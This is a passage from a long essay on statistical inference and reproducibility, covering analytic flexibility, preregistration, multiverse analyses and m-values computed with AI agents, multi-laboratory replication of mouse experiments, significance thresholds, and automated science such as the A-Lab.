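Next, each agent saw the five reports with the highest ratings. Among agents that moved to the same kind of measure, the spread of their estimates fell by 80–99%, but mostly because they copied the reports. On trading volume, 87% of the agents that had used dollars switched to shares and 68% of those that had used shares switched to dollars, without giving an analytical reason. If the researchers had seen only the final estimates, they might have mistaken this copying for growing agreement about the right method.

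The agents also used fewer approaches than people do. All 150 fitted a trend line through the years, which the wording of their instructions may have encouraged, whereas 58% of Menkveld's human teams calculated relative changes. The spread among AI agents can therefore understate how much human experts would disagree.

### What preregistration can fix

The oldest remedy for forking paths is preregistration. Before seeing the data, a researcher publishes a dated plan stating the hypothesis, the measurements, the rules for excluding data and the statistical test. The mouse laboratory would pick one of its 24 analyses in advance, so it could no longer choose the one with the smallest P-value. Its 5% error rate would then hold if the rest of the model was right.

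The plan has to cover every step from the raw recordings to the final test. If it names only the test, it leaves open how the data will be cleaned, which cases will be excluded and how the variables will be built. Brodeur, Abdul Baki and Fazio (2026), in *What We Learned from Trying to Reproduce Psychological Science*, describe how 67 teams tried to reproduce 64 recent articles from a leading psychology journal. The teams could fully reproduce 58% of the articles when they started from each article's final data set, but only 28% when they started from the raw data, mainly because it was hard to reconstruct the choices made in preparing the data.

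Preregistering a complete analysis plan does not make the chosen analysis better than the alternatives. The 73 teams in the immigration study submitted their plans before running their models, and their results still diverged. Aczel and colleagues expect preregistration to stop original papers from reporting stronger effects than later reanalyses do, but to do little to reduce disagreement between analysts. Repeating an experiment also cannot show whether the result depends on the analysis if the second laboratory copies the first one's analysis.

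### Running all the analyses

In a multiverse analysis, which Sara Steegen and colleagues proposed in 2016, the researcher runs every reasonable combination of choices and reports all the results. The laboratory would run all 24 of its analyses. If the estimates all showed a clear increase in force, the conclusion would not depend on those four choices. If the increase appeared only when the laboratory divided by tissue weight, readers would know which choice to argue about.

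Deciding what to include is difficult. Adjusting for the calcium level in each tissue after treatment, for example, would remove the effect the laboratory is looking for if the compound works by raising calcium. A few unsound options can also make most of the analyses unsound. Adding three choices, each with one sound and one unsound option, would turn the 24 analyses into 192, of which only 24 would be sound throughout. Balaji and colleagues cite a warning by Marco Del Giudice and Steven Gangestad that such uncurated multiverses can become analytic "black holes".

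A multiverse can also leave out choices that matter. In the study by Bertran's team, about a third of the 1,120 items the researchers recovered from the agents' work fell outside their prepared list of choices. Balaji and colleagues therefore build the list from the analysts' code once the analyses are done, and have a person decide which options are acceptable.

### The m-value

Miao and colleagues propose a number, the m-value, that shows how unusual a reported result is among the analyses that someone could have run. A P-value keeps the analysis fixed and considers other data that might have arisen. The m-value keeps the data fixed and considers other analyses:

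$$m = 2\min\{\Pr[T(A) \le t_0],\ \Pr[T(A) \ge t_0]\}$$

Here $t_0$ is the reported result, $A$ is an analysis drawn at random from a stated set, and $T(A)$ is the result $A$ gives on the same data. Suppose the laboratory reports t = 4.16, and only one of its other 23 analyses gives a higher value. Two of the 24 results are at least as high as the reported one, so m = 2 × 2/24, or about 0.17. A small m-value means the reported result is among the highest or lowest in the set. If the reported analysis was itself drawn at random from a large set, the m-value is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1.

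To estimate the m-value for the immigration question, the researchers used three groups of 20 agents: one group for immigration, one against it and one with no stated view. The agents fitted about 6,000 models, and 4,392 remained after an AI review. The whole process cost about $100. Across the middle 95% of the models, the estimate divided by its standard error ran from −5.3 to 2.9, so the same data could support a strong negative effect or a significant positive one. The middle 95% of the estimates themselves spanned a range 2.8 times as wide as a typical model's 95% confidence interval.

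Miao and colleagues then calculated m-values for 897 analyses by human teams. If these had been random draws from the agents' analyses, about 5% would have had an m-value below 0.05, but 13.5% did. Among statistically significant analyses, the share was 40% for the human teams and 17% for the agents. The researchers consider this consistent with substantial selective reporting.

Another possible explanation is that people use more varied methods than the agents, which would put many of their results at the edge of the agents' set even if nobody had selected them. About a fifth of the human analyses used a type of model that the agents never tried, and Gao and Xiao's agents also covered a narrower range than human analysts.

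A small m-value also doesn't mean that an analysis is wrong. Suppose 50 analysts receive readings from groups of six mice, with 60 cells measured in each group. Forty-nine treat every cell as an independent unit, and one correctly averages the readings from each mouse. The correct analysis will probably give the weakest result, which would make its m-value 2 × 1/50, or 0.04. A reviewer who understands experimental units would throw out the other 49, but the m-value then depends on having such a reviewer.

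### Screening choices before seeing the results

Gao and Xiao try to deal with this by judging the options before anyone knows what results they give. In their method, agentic multiverse analysis, separate AI agents carry out the following steps for a published paper:

1. One agent reproduces the paper's main result from the authors' data.
2. Another lists the analytical choices and the options for each.
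3. A third rates each option as valid, questionable or invalid. A valid option has to estimate the quantity the paper is about, suit the study's design and differ from the other options. This agent also chooses the significance test.
4. Another agent runs the selected combinations.
5. A reviewer checks the code, and nobody uses the results until the serious errors have gone.

This order prevents anyone from rejecting an option because they dislike its result, as blind analysis does in physics. Gao and Xiao applied the method to ten papers from a management journal, for $28 to $96 per paper. The agents listed 1,857 options and rated 952 valid, 624 questionable and 281 invalid. In the table, an analysis counts as supporting the published conclusion if its estimate has the same direction as the published one and P is below 0.05.

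| Paper | Same direction | Supports the conclusion | An important choice or check |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 100% | 30% | Definition of the outcome |
| B | 72% | 9% | Unit of treatment |
| C | 95% | 3% | Unit of treatment |
| D, first outcome | 99% | 78% | Significance test |
| D, second outcome | 40% | 7% | Selection of cases |
| E | 22% | 0% | Use of already-treated cases as controls |
| F, main result | 100% | 67% | Form of the treatment variable |
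| F, secondary result | 68% | 20% | Form of the treatment variable |
| G | 95% | 17% | Data cleaning and significance test |
| H | 77% | 0% | Significance test |
| I | 64% | 10% | Adjustment for an earlier trend |
| J | 93% | 47% | Test for an effect before treatment |

The direction of an effect usually held up better than its significance, and Paper C shows why. It studied a treatment that applied to whole areas, but it calculated standard errors for smaller units, much like counting cells instead of mice. Correcting this raised the P-value of the main result from below 0.001 to 0.15, although most estimates stayed close to the published one or above it.

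A finding can be true even if its percentage in the third column is low, because a real effect measured in a small study can easily lose significance when the analysis changes. A high percentage can also be misleading. In Paper J, 91 of 192 analyses supported the conclusion, but 90 of those also showed an apparent effect before the treatment took place.

The papers seldom discussed the choices that mattered most. Five of the ten contained an explicit reassurance which their own data did not support. One, for example, reported that its results were the same after allowing for the unit of treatment, but every version of its main result lost significance with that adjustment. When a paper did explain a choice, the assessment often supported it. Gao and Xiao did not draw all ten papers at random, so these results can't show how common such problems are.

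### Does measuring judgement make it a statistical matter?

Lew argues that statistical calculations leave a gap which judgement has to fill. One objection, based on these methods, is that if agents can make an analyst's choices thousands of times and record the results, a researcher could measure the effect of judgement and report it alongside the standard error. Judgement would then be one more source of variation to analyse statistically.

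Once somebody has chosen a set of analyses, a calculation can show how much the results vary within it, and a paper that reports this variation is more informative than one that doesn't. But reviewers disagree about which analyses belong in the set. In the study by Miao and colleagues, the AI reviewer and the majority of human reviewers gave the same verdict on 28 of 40 analyses. With pass rates of 86% and 78%, they would agree about that often even if their verdicts were unrelated. The researchers call the agreement moderate, using a statistic meant for cases where most verdicts are the same. By that statistic, the human reviewers agreed even less with one another.

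Gao and Xiao found similar disagreements when an AI model from a second company repeated their ten assessments. The two models gave the same rating to 66% of the options they had both listed and reached the same overall verdict on six papers. For Paper H, none of the analyses supported the conclusion with the significance test the first model chose, but 38% did with the test the second model chose. For Paper I, the second model did not list adjusting for the earlier trend as an option, and the share of analyses supporting the conclusion rose from 10% to 46%. Each percentage is correctly calculated for its own set of analyses, so choosing between them requires an argument about the study's design.

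Even if everyone agreed on which analyses were valid, it would be unclear what the set represented. A random sample of voters represents an electorate because of how a pollster drew it, but nobody draws analyses at random from a population of good ones. How often an option appears depends on the agents' training and instructions, and Miao and colleagues accept that an m-value is meaningful only relative to a declared set. When they rebuilt their set with another company's agents, the two versions agreed on whether m was below 0.05 for 93% of the human analyses. That is good evidence that the result does not depend on one product, but agents from different companies may still have learned to make the same choices.

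Agents from different companies can also tend towards different choices. In Gao and Xiao's study of the stock fund, 60 of 150 agents from one company measured volume in shares, compared with 34 of 35 from another. A majority vote would therefore favour dollars among the first company's agents and shares among the second's. Neither vote would help an investor, who has to decide whether the question is about money or shares.

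Comparing analyses also can't reveal a fault they all share. The laboratory's 24 analyses use the same twelve tissues, so if a warm afternoon had raised the readings taken with the compound, the 24 estimates could agree closely and all be too high.

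## Extending the conclusion beyond the experiment

Suppose the laboratory has ruled out the warm afternoon as an explanation, and all 24 analyses indicate that the compound strengthened contraction. A second laboratory then tries the compound on tissue from a different strain of mouse and finds no effect. One of the results may be due to chance, but both could also be correct, because the compound may work in one strain and not in the other.

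A conclusion has internal validity if it is true of the experiment that produced it, and external validity if it also holds for other subjects, places and times. Lew uses these terms to distinguish false positives, which lack internal validity, from correct results that don't hold beyond the experiment. He argues that better statistical methods can reduce only the false positives. The laboratory's P-value of 0.002 would be the same whether or not other strains respond to the compound.

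Lew lists several reasons why a second laboratory may fail to reproduce a correct result. The laboratory may use a different cell line or animal, overlook a detail of the method that nobody knew was important, or buy an antibody that behaves differently from the original supplier's. He thinks causes like these, rather than false positives, explain why many published leads never become treatments.

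### Fixed populations and future conditions

Some critics of formal inference argue that it suits fixed populations but not continuing processes. The statistician W. Edwards Deming drew this distinction earlier, in *On Probability As a Basis For Action* (1975), calling studies of a fixed population enumerative and studies that guide action on a process analytic. Sampling a shipload of ore to decide what to pay for it is enumerative, while comparing two drugs or two varieties of wheat is analytic.

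Deming's test is to ask whether measuring everything would answer the question. If the buyer analysed the whole shipload, they would have their answer, apart from errors in the analysis. But if the laboratory tested tissue from every living mouse of its strain, it still would not know how patients or next year's mice would respond.

In an enumerative study, random sampling lets the researcher calculate the likely error and reduce it by sampling more. Deming thought that nobody can calculate the risk of a wrong decision in an analytic study, because nobody can sample future conditions. This problem is harder than Boring's problem of unrepresentative groups, because a researcher could try to find more representative ones. An airline told Deming that nine aircraft would complete 1,250 hours of testing "under all conditions" before entering service. He asked how past tests could cover every condition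 the aircraft would meet later.

Deming concluded that only knowledge of the subject can justify extending a result beyond the experiment. On a railway he had worked with that carried iron ore, two years of tests showed that the number of loaded cars in a train had little to do with the weight in each car. The result was useful because the engineers and accountants were confident that the next year would be similar, which they could not have learned from statistical theory.

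Researchers use statistical models to extrapolate. A pharmacologist, for example, can fit a curve to the effects of several doses and use it to predict the effect of a higher dose. Deming accepted that knowledge of a subject may take the form of a model, but the accuracy of the prediction depends on the assumption that the curve keeps its shape beyond the doses tested.

He thought that experiments in convenient places could make a real though incomplete contribution. Like the mouse experiment, a randomised comparison in one clinic can show that two treatments differ under some conditions.

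### The same tests in three laboratories

Laboratories can get different results even when they try to work identically. Crabbe, Wahlsten and Dudek (1999), in *Genetics of mouse behavior*, tested several inbred strains of mice, and one strain with a disabled gene, on six behaviours in three laboratories at the same time. The laboratories used the same apparatus and protocols and matched many features of the animals' surroundings. The strains differed markedly on every behaviour, but behaviour also differed systematically between laboratories. On some tests, the size of the difference between strains depended on the laboratory.

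If every mouse in one laboratory is more active by the same amount, the difference between two strains stays the same, just as the difference between two readings stays the same when a force gauge reads 1 unit too high. But if the difference between the strains varies from one laboratory to another, which statisticians call an interaction, a result from one laboratory may be wrong for another.

Wahlsten and colleagues later found that these interactions were common but fairly small (discussed in MacKay and Anholt, 2007). They averaged 17% of the main effect for how much the mice moved and 18% for their preference for alcohol. Differences between strains held up in different places and over many decades. Someone relying on a single laboratory would probably have got the broad pattern right but the sizes of some differences wrong.

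### When standardisation makes results harder to repeat

Laboratories usually keep their animals as alike as possible in age, strain and housing. This reduces the variation between readings, so a test can detect smaller effects with fewer animals. Helene Richter and colleagues have argued that it can also make results harder to reproduce. Each laboratory's result applies to one narrow set of conditions, and another laboratory will standardise on a slightly different set. Standardising narrows each laboratory's confidence interval without bringing the true effects in the two laboratories any closer together.

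The remedy they propose is to vary the conditions deliberately. *The Snark was a Boojum* (2015) describes early experiments in which this gave more stable results and fewer false positives than standardisation. Tests across several laboratories have been less encouraging. In *Effect of Population Heterogenization on the Reproducibility of Mouse Behavior* (2011), Richter, Garner and colleagues had six laboratories each order 64 female mice and compare two strains on five behavioural tests. Varying the animals' ages and cages helped a little, but not enough to offset the large differences between laboratories. In *Using mice from different breeding sites fails to improve replicability of results* (2023), six laboratories mixed mice from several breeding sites. This did not bring their results closer together, probably because the breeding site had little effect.

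*Heterogenising study samples across testing time improves reproducibility of behavioural data* (2019) reports that spreading tests over different times of day improved reproducibility. Deliberate variation helps only if researchers vary something that affects the results, and they have to know or guess what that is.

The surest way to include the differences between laboratories is to use several laboratories. *Reproducibility of preclinical animal research improves with heterogeneity of study samples* (Voelkl, Vogt and colleagues, 2018) estimated how much this helps, using 440 published studies of 13 treatments in animals with stroke, heart attack or breast cancer. Fifty of the studies tested whether cooling rodents after a stroke reduces brain damage, and on average it reduced the damaged volume by 48%. The researchers simulated experiments with 12 treated and 12 control animals, drawing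 the readings from one of these 50 studies or from several. They counted how often the 95% confidence interval contained the average effect, and how often the experiment failed to find a significant effect.

| Laboratories sharing the 24 animals | Intervals that contained the average effect | Experiments that missed the effect |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 48% | 18% |
| 2 | 73% | 14% |
| 3 | 83% | 13% |
| 4 | 87% | 13% |

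Using more animals in one laboratory made the intervals less likely to contain the average, just as taking more readings did with the faulty force gauge. In very small experiments, however, spreading the animals across laboratories made the effect easier to miss. With 12 animals in total, 30% of experiments missed it when they used one laboratory and 36% when they used three.

The target was an average over studies that used different strains and sometimes different species, so an interval could miss it and still be right for the laboratory that produced it. The 48% figure therefore does not mean that half the laboratories were wrong about their own animals. Voelkl and colleagues accept that results may vary less in a planned study with a single strain.

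Laboratories can also reduce the variation by agreeing on a common protocol. *Testing the reproducibility of ecological studies on insect behavior* (2025) cites a study of drugs in mice in which this brought results much closer together. In its own experiments on sawflies and flour beetles, treatment effects still differed between laboratories that used the same protocol. A common protocol can narrow the conclusion, too. If every laboratory uses young male mice of one strain, their agreement shows little about females or older mice.

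### What replication programmes have found

Published findings in laboratory biology often fail when other researchers repeat the experiments. Errington, Mathur and colleagues (2021), in *Investigating the replicability of preclinical cancer biology*, repeated 50 experiments from 23 prominent papers. Of the effects originally reported as positive, 39% were significant in the same direction when repeated, and the typical effect was 85% smaller.

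The Brazilian Reproducibility Initiative looked at more ordinary research by selecting experiments from a wide range of Brazilian articles rather than influential ones. *Estimating the replicability of Brazilian biomedical science* (2025) covers three common methods: a test of cell survival, a measure of gene activity and a maze that measures anxiety in rodents. Fifty-six laboratories carried out 143 replications. A committee that had not seen the results rejected 53 replications, including 12 solely because the laboratory had used the wrong experimental unit. The other 90 covered 45 experiments.

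The success rate depended on how the researchers defined success. When they combined the replications of each experiment, 9 of the 45 experiments (20%) showed a significant effect in the original direction. By a more lenient standard, 17 of 39 original estimates (44%) were within the range that the replications predicted for a further experiment. The typical difference between groups dropped from 80% in the original papers to 8% in the replications. Some of that drop was to be expected, because the programme had selected significant results to replicate.

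A failed replication could mean that the original was a false positive, that the effect depends on the conditions, or that the second laboratory made a mistake. The Brazilian programme could partly separate these explanations because it assigned each experiment to three laboratories. If the three agree with each other but not with the original paper, the original result is the most likely to be wrong. If the three disagree, they must differ in their conditions or in how they carried out the experiment.

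The original results differed from the replications by more than the replications differed from one another, which suggests selective publication or low power in the original work. But the replications also varied considerably, although the laboratories did not know the original results and had no obvious reason to favour any outcome. Only nine experiments had three valid replications, and laboratories departed from their registered protocols in 95% of cases. The programme therefore supports Lew's view that false positives are only part of the problem, but it can't show how large a part they are.

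*Hypothesizing an effect size by considering individual variation* (2026) suggests that varying effects may be enough to explain many failed replications. It recommends thinking of a study and its replication as two different collections of people and situations, which need not share one true effect. *The Difference Between "Replicable" and "Not Replicable" Is Not Itself Scientifically Replicable* (2026) shows that such variation limits replication however large the samples are. If the true effect varies between laboratories according to a normal distribution with mean θ and standard deviation σ, the share of very large replications that find an effect in the expected direction is Φ(θ/σ). When θ and σ are both 0.5, the share is 84%. If σ is 1.5 instead, it falls to 63%, and the other 37% of laboratories will correctly find an effect in the opposite direction.

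### How much the standard error leaves out

The usual standard error covers only chance variation between samples from one population. Holzmeister, Johannesson and colleagues (2024), in *Heterogeneity in effect size estimates*, measured how much larger it would have to be to allow for other populations, study designs or analyses. They reviewed large collaborative projects, mostly in psychology, and calculated

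$$H = \sqrt{\frac{\sigma^2 + \tau^2}{\sigma^2}}$$

Here σ is the ordinary standard error and τ is the standard deviation of the true effects across populations, designs or analyses. If H is 2, the standard error should be twice as large. The last column of the table gives the chance, for each median H, that an ordinary 95% interval contains the average effect, assuming normal distributions.

| What varies | Number of estimates | Median H | Chance that a "95%" interval contains the average effect |
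|---|---|---|---|
| Population | 70 | 1.08 | 93% |
| Study design | 11 | 3.36 | 44% |
| Analysis | 5 | 4.08 | 37% |

*Competition and moral behavior* (2023) provides one of the estimates for study design. Researchers randomly assigned participants to 45 experiments that tested the same hypothesis in different ways. A standard measure of disagreement between the results was 181, whereas chance alone would have produced an average of about 44.

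Holzmeister and colleagues calculate how this affects the chance that a hypothesis with a significant result is true. Suppose 30% of the hypotheses in a field are true, and each study has 90% power at the 5% level. If H is 1, the chance is 88.5%. If H is 2 and the hypothesis concerns the average effect across designs, the chance falls to 49.2%, mainly because about 33% of studies then give a significant result even when the average effect is zero.

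The small figure for populations may be misleading, since most of the samples were university students in Western countries. H also rises with sample size. At the median τ for study designs, 0.23 standard deviations, H is about 1.5 with 50 people per group and about 3.8 with 500, because a larger sample reduces the ordinary standard error but not τ.

Holzmeister and colleagues say that a cautious reading of their results would mean roughly doubling the standard error, but they think it is too early to recommend a particular multiplier. Doubling it for the mouse experiment would widen the interval from 11–37 units to about −2 to 50, which includes zero. However, their results come from psychology, and nobody has shown that they apply to mouse muscle.

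### Sampling laboratories as well as mice

Statisticians can answer Lew and Deming by sampling several laboratories and including the variation between them in the model. *Genotype-environment interactions in mouse behavior* (2005) proposed this in response to the experiment by Crabbe and his colleagues.

Suppose the compound's true effect varies between laboratories with a standard deviation of 8 units, while readings within each group have a standard deviation of 10 as before. With n tissues per group in total, divided equally among k laboratories, the standard error of the average effect across laboratories is

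$$\sqrt{\frac{2 \times 10^2}{n} + \frac{8^2}{k}}$$

| Tissues in total | Laboratories | Standard error |
|---|---|---|
| 12 | 1 | 9.9 units |
| 1,200 | 1 | 8.0 units |
| 12 | 3 | 7.4 units |
| 12 | 6 | 6.6 units |

Testing two tissues in each of six laboratories would give a better estimate of the average effect across laboratories than testing 1,200 tissues in one. Lew's claim therefore needs a qualification. Better analysis of one laboratory's data can't show whether the result will hold elsewhere, but running the experiment in several laboratories can show how much results vary among laboratories like those in the study.

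Two laboratories are rarely enough for a formal conclusion about laboratories in general. If the analysis treats each laboratory's result as one observation, the average must be at least 12.7 standard errors from zero to be significant at the 5% level with two laboratories, but only 2.6 with six.

A single laboratory can also take an estimate of the variation from earlier studies, an approach that Voelkl and colleagues discuss. With the figure of 8 units, the laboratory's result would be 2.4 standard errors from zero instead of 4.16, and P would be about 0.02 instead of 0.002. Unlike a stricter threshold for everyone, this approach requires stronger evidence only where results are known to vary. But reliable estimates don't exist for most kinds of animal study, and the laboratory's own twelve readings contain no information about the 8 units.

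### Choosing what the sample should resemble

The model treats the laboratories in a study as a random sample from a wider group, which somebody has to define. *Kernel-based External Validity of Experimental Studies* (2026) requires researchers to do this explicitly, by stating which conditions stay fixed, which vary and how the varying ones are distributed. In one case it describes, the number of worked examples given to a language model is fixed, while the starting position of the pieces in a puzzle is drawn at random from a pool. The results then support a conclusion about positions like those in the pool, when the language model is given that number of worked examples.

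Teams that plan studies across several laboratories face the same choice. *Strengthening translational preclinical research through confirmatory multi-laboratory studies* (2026) recommends central protocols but warns against harmonising everything. The sepsis study in *Assessing the effects of fluids and antibiotics in an acute murine model* (2026) will use the same procedures, supplies and source of mice at every site. It will include both sexes and let facilities and staff experience vary between sites. Its results will therefore show how much those differences matter, but not whether mice from another supplier would respond differently.

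Experiments on mice cannot show how much an effect differs between mice and people, however many laboratories run them. To judge that difference, the pharmacologist needs to know whether human muscle handles calcium in the same way as mouse muscle and whether the compound reaches human muscle at a similar concentration.

Even a perfectly representative sample may be used to estimate the wrong quantity. Deming imagined a trial of two wheat treatments on plots chosen at random from all the farmland in the world. It would estimate an average over many soils and climates, which is of little use to a farmer with one soil and one climate. He thought it better to choose a few very different conditions and compare the treatments in each. He also quoted a colleague's example of strophanthin, a heart drug that works badly in patients who have already taken digitalis. A doctor needs to know the drug's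 effect in that group more than its effect in the average patient.

Representative samples can also be a poor choice for small pilot trials, as Li, Namkoong and Scheinfeld (2026) show in *When Representative Samples Produce Worse Outcomes*. They consider a pilot whose significance test alone decides whether a treatment goes on to a larger trial. If the pilot has a large budget, its participants should match the target population, because otherwise it may precisely measure an effect that has the opposite sign in that population. If the budget is very small, chance is the greater danger, and researchers do best to recruit from a single group. The best group combines a large expected effect, a response that predicts the target population's, and low recruitment costs. Researchers can look up the costs but must judge the other two before they have the data.

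The Brazilian programme provides some evidence about how good such judgements are. Before the replications began, 70 researchers read summaries of the experiments and predicted which would succeed. The experiments they rated as more likely to succeed tended to produce stronger evidence, with a rank correlation of 0.46, but they overestimated how many would succeed.

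## How far the inference can be automated

The researchers who predicted which Brazilian experiments would replicate did better than chance, but they were too optimistic. If human judgement is this imperfect, a rule or a machine might do better. Lew warns that statistics is not a set of rules for making "automated scientific inferences", but people use the word "automated" for three quite different arrangements:

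- A fixed rule turns a number into a verdict, such as "significant if P is below 0.05".
- A set pipeline is a machine that carries out steps its designers chose in advance, from running the experiment to naming the result.
- An AI agent decides what to do next as it goes along, and draws on knowledge of the field that it learned from papers, textbooks and other text.

Lew argues that a statistical result needs an informed interpreter. The argument is directed at fixed rules, which contain no knowledge of mouse muscle. A pipeline contains whatever knowledge its designers built into it. An AI agent may have extensive knowledge of muscle, so the argument doesn't exclude it, but only testing can show whether its knowledge and reasoning are good enough.

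### One threshold for a whole paper

In 2015 the *British Journal of Pharmacology* told its authors to choose one threshold for significance, usually 0.05, and use it throughout a paper. Under this rule, the mouse laboratory would mark its result with an asterisk meaning "P < 0.05", and would give the same asterisk to a second experiment with P = 0.04.

Lew calls this a bad instruction. It throws away most of the evidence in a P-value, since 0.04 and 0.06 are nearly the same evidence but lead to opposite conclusions. It tempts researchers to stop there instead of weighing the result against theory and other experiments. It also permits claims on weak evidence. By one common calculation, a P-value of 0.05 favours a real effect over no effect by at most about 2.5 to 1, compared with about 30 to 1 for 0.002. Surprising claims need stronger evidence than routine ones, but a laboratory that must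 use one threshold throughout can't set a stricter one for them.

The journal's editors had a practical reason for imposing rules. Curtis, Alexander and colleagues (2022), in *Planning experiments*, explain that the journal had previously offered advice on good practice, and that authors had not changed what they did. They also resisted requests to show several thresholds in one paper, because readers tend to take P < 0.001 as a sign of a bigger or more important effect. That is a fair worry when the experiments differ in size. (For two experiments with the same group sizes and similar variation, a smaller P-value does go with a bigger difference.)

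A more general defence of a rule is that a threshold fixed beforehand restrains wishful judgement. Without one, a pharmacologist who hoped for an effect can always find a reason to call P = 0.06 "nearly significant", but will seldom call P = 0.04 "nearly insignificant".

The editors checked how many papers in a sample of issues reported following the rules. Combining their figures for each year gives the following:

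| What the paper reported | 2014 (30 papers) | 2021 (41 papers) |
|---|---|---|
| A single threshold for P | 17% | 93% |
| Statistical comparisons only with five or more per group | 20% | 95% |
| Randomisation | 7% | 59% |
| Blind analysis | 3% | 49% |

Everything improved after the rules came in, but awareness of these problems was also growing elsewhere, so the rules may not account for all of the improvement. By 2021 nearly all the papers followed the rule about the threshold, which authors can satisfy at the last minute by editing the text. Far fewer reported randomisation or blinding, which authors have to plan for. Yet randomisation, unlike a threshold, can protect a laboratory from faults like the warm afternoon.

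Lew's objections apply to rules that draw the conclusion, not to rules about how to run an experiment, which leave the researcher free to decide what the results mean. Even restraining wishful thinking doesn't require a threshold. If a laboratory must report exact P-values, it can't disguise a 0.06, and readers can also tell a result of 0.002 from one of 0.04.

The journal has moved some way in this direction. The 2022 guidance let authors report exact P-values if they explained what these meant. *Guidance on the planning and reporting of experimental design and analysis* (Curtis, Alexander and colleagues, 2025) still asks authors to state their threshold, which it says is almost always 0.05. But it also says the journal will consider papers with no statistical analysis, such as a study of tissue from one family with a rare genetic condition. Authors then have to persuade the referees in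 some other way.

### Why the rule spread

Statisticians have criticised the routine use of 0.05 for more than sixty years, but it persists. Ting (2026), in *The Rise of Null Hypothesis Significance Testing (NHST)*, thinks it has survived because it solved a social problem. Before the Second World War, only three American universities had a statistics department. After the war, government money brought more than two million veterans into higher education, and federal funding for university research grew from $138 million in 1953 to over $1.6 billion in 1970. Universities needed far more statistics teachers than they had, and people who had taught themselves from textbooks ended up teaching many of the courses.

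Fisher's test required users to judge each case in the light of their evidence and ideas, while Neyman and Pearson's required them to specify an alternative hypothesis and weigh the consequences of error. Textbook writers dropped both requirements and kept a procedure that a beginner could follow: assume no effect, calculate P and compare it with 0.05. Ting calls this procedure "procedurally self-sufficient". A teacher can mark it, an editor can check it, and a grant officer can rely on it, even if none of them knows the subject or agrees with the others about what makes research valuable.

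Ting's history explains well why better teaching has not solved the problem. Its evidence that the expansion of universities was the main cause is weaker, because it doesn't compare fields that grew quickly with fields that grew slowly. It also leaves open whether science would have done better without the rule, since thousands of poorly trained researchers using their own judgement might have made even more false claims. But Ting does give reformers a reason for caution. Some researchers now use Bayes factors in the same mechanical way, so replacing one number with another may not change the habit.

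### When formulas predict better than experts

The strongest evidence against relying on judgement comes from Meehl, who also criticised significance testing. In a 1954 book, he compared two ways of predicting how people will behave, such as whether a prisoner will reoffend or a patient will respond to treatment. In clinical prediction, an expert considers the facts of a case and forms an opinion. In mechanical prediction, a formula combines the facts in the same way every time. Meehl found that the formulas nearly always did at least as well as the experts.

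In 2000, William Grove and colleagues pooled 136 studies from medicine and psychology that compared formulas with expert judgement. The formulas were about 10% more accurate on average. Depending on the analysis, formulas were clearly better in 33–47% of the studies and experts in only 6–16%. Experienced experts had no particular advantage. Experts did worse relative to the formulas when they had interviewed the person, perhaps because a vivid impression distracted them from more useful facts.

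These results are evidence against letting an expert's overall impression override a calculation, but the tasks had three features that most research lacks. The same question came up repeatedly, somebody had already decided which facts to record, and the formula could be built from past cases whose true answers were known. A parole board can learn from thousands of earlier prisoners, whereas the mouse laboratory has one compound, twelve readings and no list of past experiments in which a warm room did or did not cause the difference.

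Meehl himself recognised the limits of formulas. Suppose a formula gives a 90% chance that a certain professor will go to the cinema tonight. Anyone who learns that the professor has just broken a leg should ignore the formula, even if the data behind it include no broken legs. The warm afternoon is the same kind of exception. The danger is that experts see such exceptions too often and abandon the formula when they should trust it.

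Some parts of research resemble Meehl's tasks, though choosing what to measure and noticing that the question is wrong do not. For example, a company that screens thousands of compounds a year could build a formula to predict which ones will succeed in later tests, and Grove's results suggest that it should.

### Disciplining expert judgement

Brownstein (2018), in *Perspective from the Literature on the Role of Expert Judgment*, gives an example of investigators asking the wrong question. Love Canal was a neighbourhood near Niagara Falls, built around a chemical waste site. Investigators tested whether people who lived closer to the site had more health problems, and wrongly concluded that the area was safe. A scientist with detailed records from the residents suspected that the chemicals were travelling along the beds of old streams. A second investigation compared homes built over former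 streams with homes on dry land, and found a strong association between living over a former stream and health problems.

The original test was reasonable, and changing its threshold would not have suggested the idea about streams. The scientist's suspicion didn't settle the matter either, but it led to a specific prediction that the data could have contradicted.

Brownstein's definition also limits expert opinion to claims that fall within the expert's own field and for which the expert gives a strong justification. "Muscle contracts harder in the warmth, and the compound group was tested last" meets this standard because a colleague can check both parts, whereas "I have worked with muscle for thirty years and I don't believe it" does not.

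Researchers can discipline their judgement about error rates in a similar way by writing down, before the experiment, which mistakes would be worse and why. Brownstein reports that this is uncommon. Statisticians and specialists also have to talk to each other, because the statistician knows what the test assumes and the specialist knows whether muscle data are likely to meet that assumption.

### Machines that run a set pipeline

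*The Past and Future of AI Scientists* (King, 2026) describes Adam, a robot that ran its own experiments on the genes of baker's yeast in the 2000s. Adam stored biological knowledge and competing hypotheses as logical statements. It chose experiments that would help distinguish the hypotheses, carried them out, and revised the probability of each hypothesis. King, who led the work, considers Adam the first machine to discover new scientific knowledge in this way. He also led the work on its successor, Eve, which screened possible drugs. But a machine like Adam can choose only among hypotheses that its logical language can express, and King notes that inventing new concepts remains a hard problem.

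The A-Lab, at Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory in California, shows what can happen when the right answer is missing from the list. It was designed to make inorganic compounds that computer calculations had predicted to be stable. Software proposed a recipe for each compound, and robots mixed the powders and heated them in a furnace. The lab then measured how the product scattered X-rays. Crystals produce a pattern of peaks that depends on how their atoms are arranged, so software could compare it with the patterns expected from known and predicted structures. If too little of the target had formed, the software chose another recipe. In November 2023 the team reported in *Nature* that the A-Lab had made 41 new compounds out of 58 targets in 17 days.

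A group that included the chemists Leslie Schoop and Robert Palgrave reviewed the products and concluded in a 2024 critique that the A-Lab had discovered no new materials. In the predicted structures, each element had its own positions in the crystal, but in real crystals similar elements often share positions at random, which makes the crystal disordered. An ordered crystal should produce some X-ray peaks that a disordered one does not. The critics thought that about two-thirds of the claimed successes were probably disordered compounds that were already known, and that the automated analysis of the X-ray patterns was not yet reliable.

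Gerbrand Ceder, who led the A-Lab team, accepted that a person could analyse the patterns better, but said the aim was to show what an autonomous laboratory could achieve. The robots did make solid products from recipes that software chose, with little human help. The dispute was over what those products were and whether they were new.

The mistake resembles the one made about K2-18b, where comparing two models could not show that propyne fitted the data as well as dimethyl sulfide. The A-Lab's software could report a good match with an ordered structure without testing a disordered one. An experienced crystallographer would probably have thought of disorder, and the designers could have built that knowledge into the pipeline. An automated inference therefore still depends on judgements, which the designers make beforehand and the machine applies, good or bad, to every sample.

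### Controlling errors when an agent chooses the tests

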